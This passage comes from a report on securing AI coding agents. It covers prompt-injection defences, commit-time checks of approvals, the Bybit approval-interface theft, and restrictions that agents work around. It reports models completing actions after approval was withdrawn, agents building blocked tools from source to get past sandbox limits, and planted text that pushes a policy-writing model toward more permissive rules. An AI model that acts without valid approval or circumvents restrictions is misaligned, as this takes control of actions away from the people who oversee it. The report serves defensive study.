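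Other tests are less encouraging. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 17.5 to 2.5 percent, but the agent's task score was only 27.5 percent. With PromptArmor, a different defence, 7.5 percent of attacks succeeded and the task score was 90 percent. *INFUSE* (2026) found that a CaMeL-style control barely changed the success rate of attacks on agents that write free-form shell commands, though the paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation of CaMeL.

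### When circumstances change after the check

An agent may read an approval, spend an hour preparing a release, and publish it after the owner has withdrawn the approval. If the publishing service checks only that the software and its destination haven't changed, it will accept the release.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in three agent products. In five, something changed between approval and execution, such as the contents of a script the user had approved. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments the user couldn't see. Thirteen of the advisories concern one product, so the collection doesn't show how common the problem is.

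Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service checks the agent's authority and makes the change in one indivisible step. The approval must still be in force and cover this exact request, and the facts it relied on must still be true.

All of these conditions have to hold for the same approval. Suppose someone approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone approves the change again but later withdraws the second approval. No approval still in force covers version 8, but a careless check could allow the change because the first approval is still in force and the second matches the current version.

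When a proxy checks a request and then forwards it, the approval can change in the short time between the two steps. In Santos-Grueiro's design for systems where one service manages approvals and another makes the requested change, the approval service issues a reservation that works once, for one exact request, and soon expires. The other service uses up the reservation as it makes the change. If the owner withdraws approval after the reservation is issued, the change may still go through, but only until the reservation expires.

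Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models notice such changes by themselves. The instructions allowed the action only while the approval and its conditions held, and one of these changed partway through. Without a notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the unauthorized action in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed it once and Sonnet never did. When the models got no notice but could look up the current status, GPT-5.6 Sol usually did and completed two unauthorized actions. Sonnet looked it up in 12 runs and completed 22 unauthorized actions.

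In another experiment, three models had to fix bugs and publish the results, but the owner withdrew approval before publication. A service that didn't check the approval published all 12 releases, whose code had passed its tests, while a service with the full check published none. In 11 of the 12 runs with the full check, the agent published to a separately approved test environment instead, as its instructions allowed. The experiment built the rule into the service, so the refusals were guaranteed, but these runs also show that agents can continue useful work after a refusal.

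Checking the approval, issuing a reservation and making the change typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds in total, so the delay is small. Unnecessary refusals are a bigger problem. If an approval covers one version of a ticket, any edit to the ticket invalidates the approval, even an edit to an unrelated field. When 16 workers tried to update the same item at once, one succeeded and the other 15 were refused. The service also has to support the check, and a company that uses someone else's code-hosting service usually can't add it. The company's proxy can shorten the time between the check and the change by checking just before it forwards the request.

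### Approving what will actually happen

In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency from a wallet belonging to the exchange Bybit. Several people had to approve each transaction from the wallet, using a web interface made by the company Safe. According to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, the approvers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer but were approving a request that gave the attackers control of the wallet.

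The attackers didn't need to steal the signers' keys, because the signers used the keys for them. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reports that the security company Sygnia traced the theft to malicious code from Safe's systems and had found no compromise of Bybit's own. However, CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack* reports that the attackers did use stolen credentials at Safe, namely active cloud access tokens from a developer's infected laptop.

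Requiring several signers didn't help much, because they all relied on the same interface. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that Sygnia found the altered script on every machine used to start and sign the transaction. The signers also used hardware wallets, devices that store a key and have their own display. CertiK's *Bybit incident technical analysis* relays an account in which one signer said he hadn't checked the transaction on his device. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit crypto theft* also reports that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on their devices.

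An approval screen should therefore show the exact request that will be carried out, and any change to the request should invalidate the approval. For the coding agent, the proxy, not the agent, should show the reviewer the repository, the branch and the complete change, and then send exactly that. The screen also has to run somewhere the attacker can't alter it.

People who approve an agent's requests have to read the details, which are longer and harder to understand than the agent's summary. Someone who has to approve 50 requests a day will probably stop reading them. A company can reserve approval for a few important actions, such as merging code or paying a new supplier, but it has to rely on other protections for the rest.

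### What restrictions do to an agent's work

Davidovich and colleagues measured how much security restrictions reduce the success of coding agents. They tested 12 models, each with its own agent software, on 89 programming tasks under three levels of restriction. At the first level, the agent had full administrator rights, an open network and a writable file system. The second level removed only the administrator rights. The third also limited network access to 205 common developer sites plus the model provider's own, made most of the file system read-only, and restricted the agent's rights further.

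Under the strictest policy, every model succeeded less often and cost more to run. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, while its cost rose by 21.4 percent. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3 percent.

Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest policy because they required something it forbade. The table shows the results for the other 82, averaged over all the models.

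| Outcome (percent of runs) | No restrictions | No administrator rights | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5 | 66.9 | 65.1 |
| Ran out of time | 12.0 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| Wrong solution | 12.8 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Stopped early | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

About three quarters of the loss came from removing administrator rights. The limits on network and files and the removal of further rights added less than two points to the loss. Agents rarely gave up when blocked. In the two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues examined most closely, nearly all the extra cost came from agents' workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from its source code.

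The losses were also fairly predictable. Success fell from 73.8 to 71.8 percent on 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked under the strictest policy, and from 70.3 to 54.5 percent on the 32 that needed a different solution. A company could therefore try a few known solutions under a new policy before giving the work to an agent.

Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the restrictions hindered the agents, but not how well they stopped attacks. They deliberately did not tailor the list of sites to the tasks, and the agents received no explanation when a request failed. A policy written for one task, with clear reasons for each refusal, might hinder agents less. But the experiment restricted a sandbox, so it gives only a rough idea of how much checks on requests to a code-hosting service would hinder them.

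### Who writes the policy

A policy fitted to a task can still make an agent fail at it more often. *INFUSE* tested such policies with Progent, a system that checks tool calls against rules, and found that they lowered task success by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models measured. In Progent's own evaluation, which Singh and Srinivasa summarize, the attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, while success on ordinary tasks fell only from 79.4 to 76.3 percent. One likely reason is that Progent was designed for tools with named inputs, whereas the agents in *INFUSE* wrote shell commands, which can express the same action in many ways.

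Someone also has to write a policy for every kind of task, and a company with hundreds of kinds may want a model to help. CELLMATE protects the policy by keeping untrusted text away from that model, but then the model can't detect that a bug comes from a shared library in another repository. If the model reads the code, an attacker can plant text there that argues for a more permissive policy.

Nikolaou and colleagues let a model draft rules only in ten fixed forms, such as "this action may happen only after that one". Ordinary software then rejects any rule that refers to an unknown tool and translates the rest into logic. These steps prevent malformed rules, but a well-formed rule can still be mistaken. If a user asks an agent to fix the checkout and tidy up its old branches, the model might write a valid rule that lets the agent delete everyone's old branches. An error in a policy can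 do more harm than an error in one request, because the proxy will apply the policy to every later request.

According to Singh and Srinivasa, Progent automatically accepts policy changes that only remove permissions and requires approval for any change that adds them. A misled model can therefore stop an agent from working, but can't give it more authority without approval. This approval has the same weakness as any other, because the person giving it has to understand what the new rule allows.

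### One proxy with every credential

A proxy that holds credentials for many agents is a valuable target, because an attacker who takes it over can use every credential without going through the policy and may be able to copy them. Santos-Grueiro's guarantees don't apply if an attacker controls one of the components the system trusts. The theft Hartman describes from machines running LiteLLM shows how much an attacker can gain from software that holds keys for many services.

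Suppose 20 agents each hold one credential, and an attacker has an independent 2 percent chance per year of breaking into each agent. The chance of losing at least one credential in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent, and the chance of losing all 20 is practically zero. If the company moves the credentials into a proxy with a 1 percent chance per year of a break-in, the chance of losing any credential falls to 1 percent, and the expected loss falls from 0.4 credentials a year to 0.2. But a single break-in now exposes all 20, which could be much worse than losing one credential at a time.

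One argument for a single proxy is that a company can inspect and update one program more easily than 20. Santos-Grueiro's software gives some support for this. The part that decides whether an approval is valid has 227 lines and worked unchanged with several services, so someone could review it once. But each service also needed its own code to translate requests, and a mistake in that code could make the shared part refuse a valid request. Singh and Srinivasa's experiment is another reason to inspect the whole route a request takes, because the program outside their sandbox delivered secrets that the sandbox alone would have kept in.

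The company can limit the damage by giving the proxy narrow, short-lived tokens where services offer them. It can also divide the credentials among several proxies. With four proxies holding five credentials each, a break-in at one proxy exposes five credentials instead of 20, and a failure of one proxy stops only some of the agents. But the company then has four programs to keep secure, and if they all run the same software, one flaw could still expose all 20 credentials.
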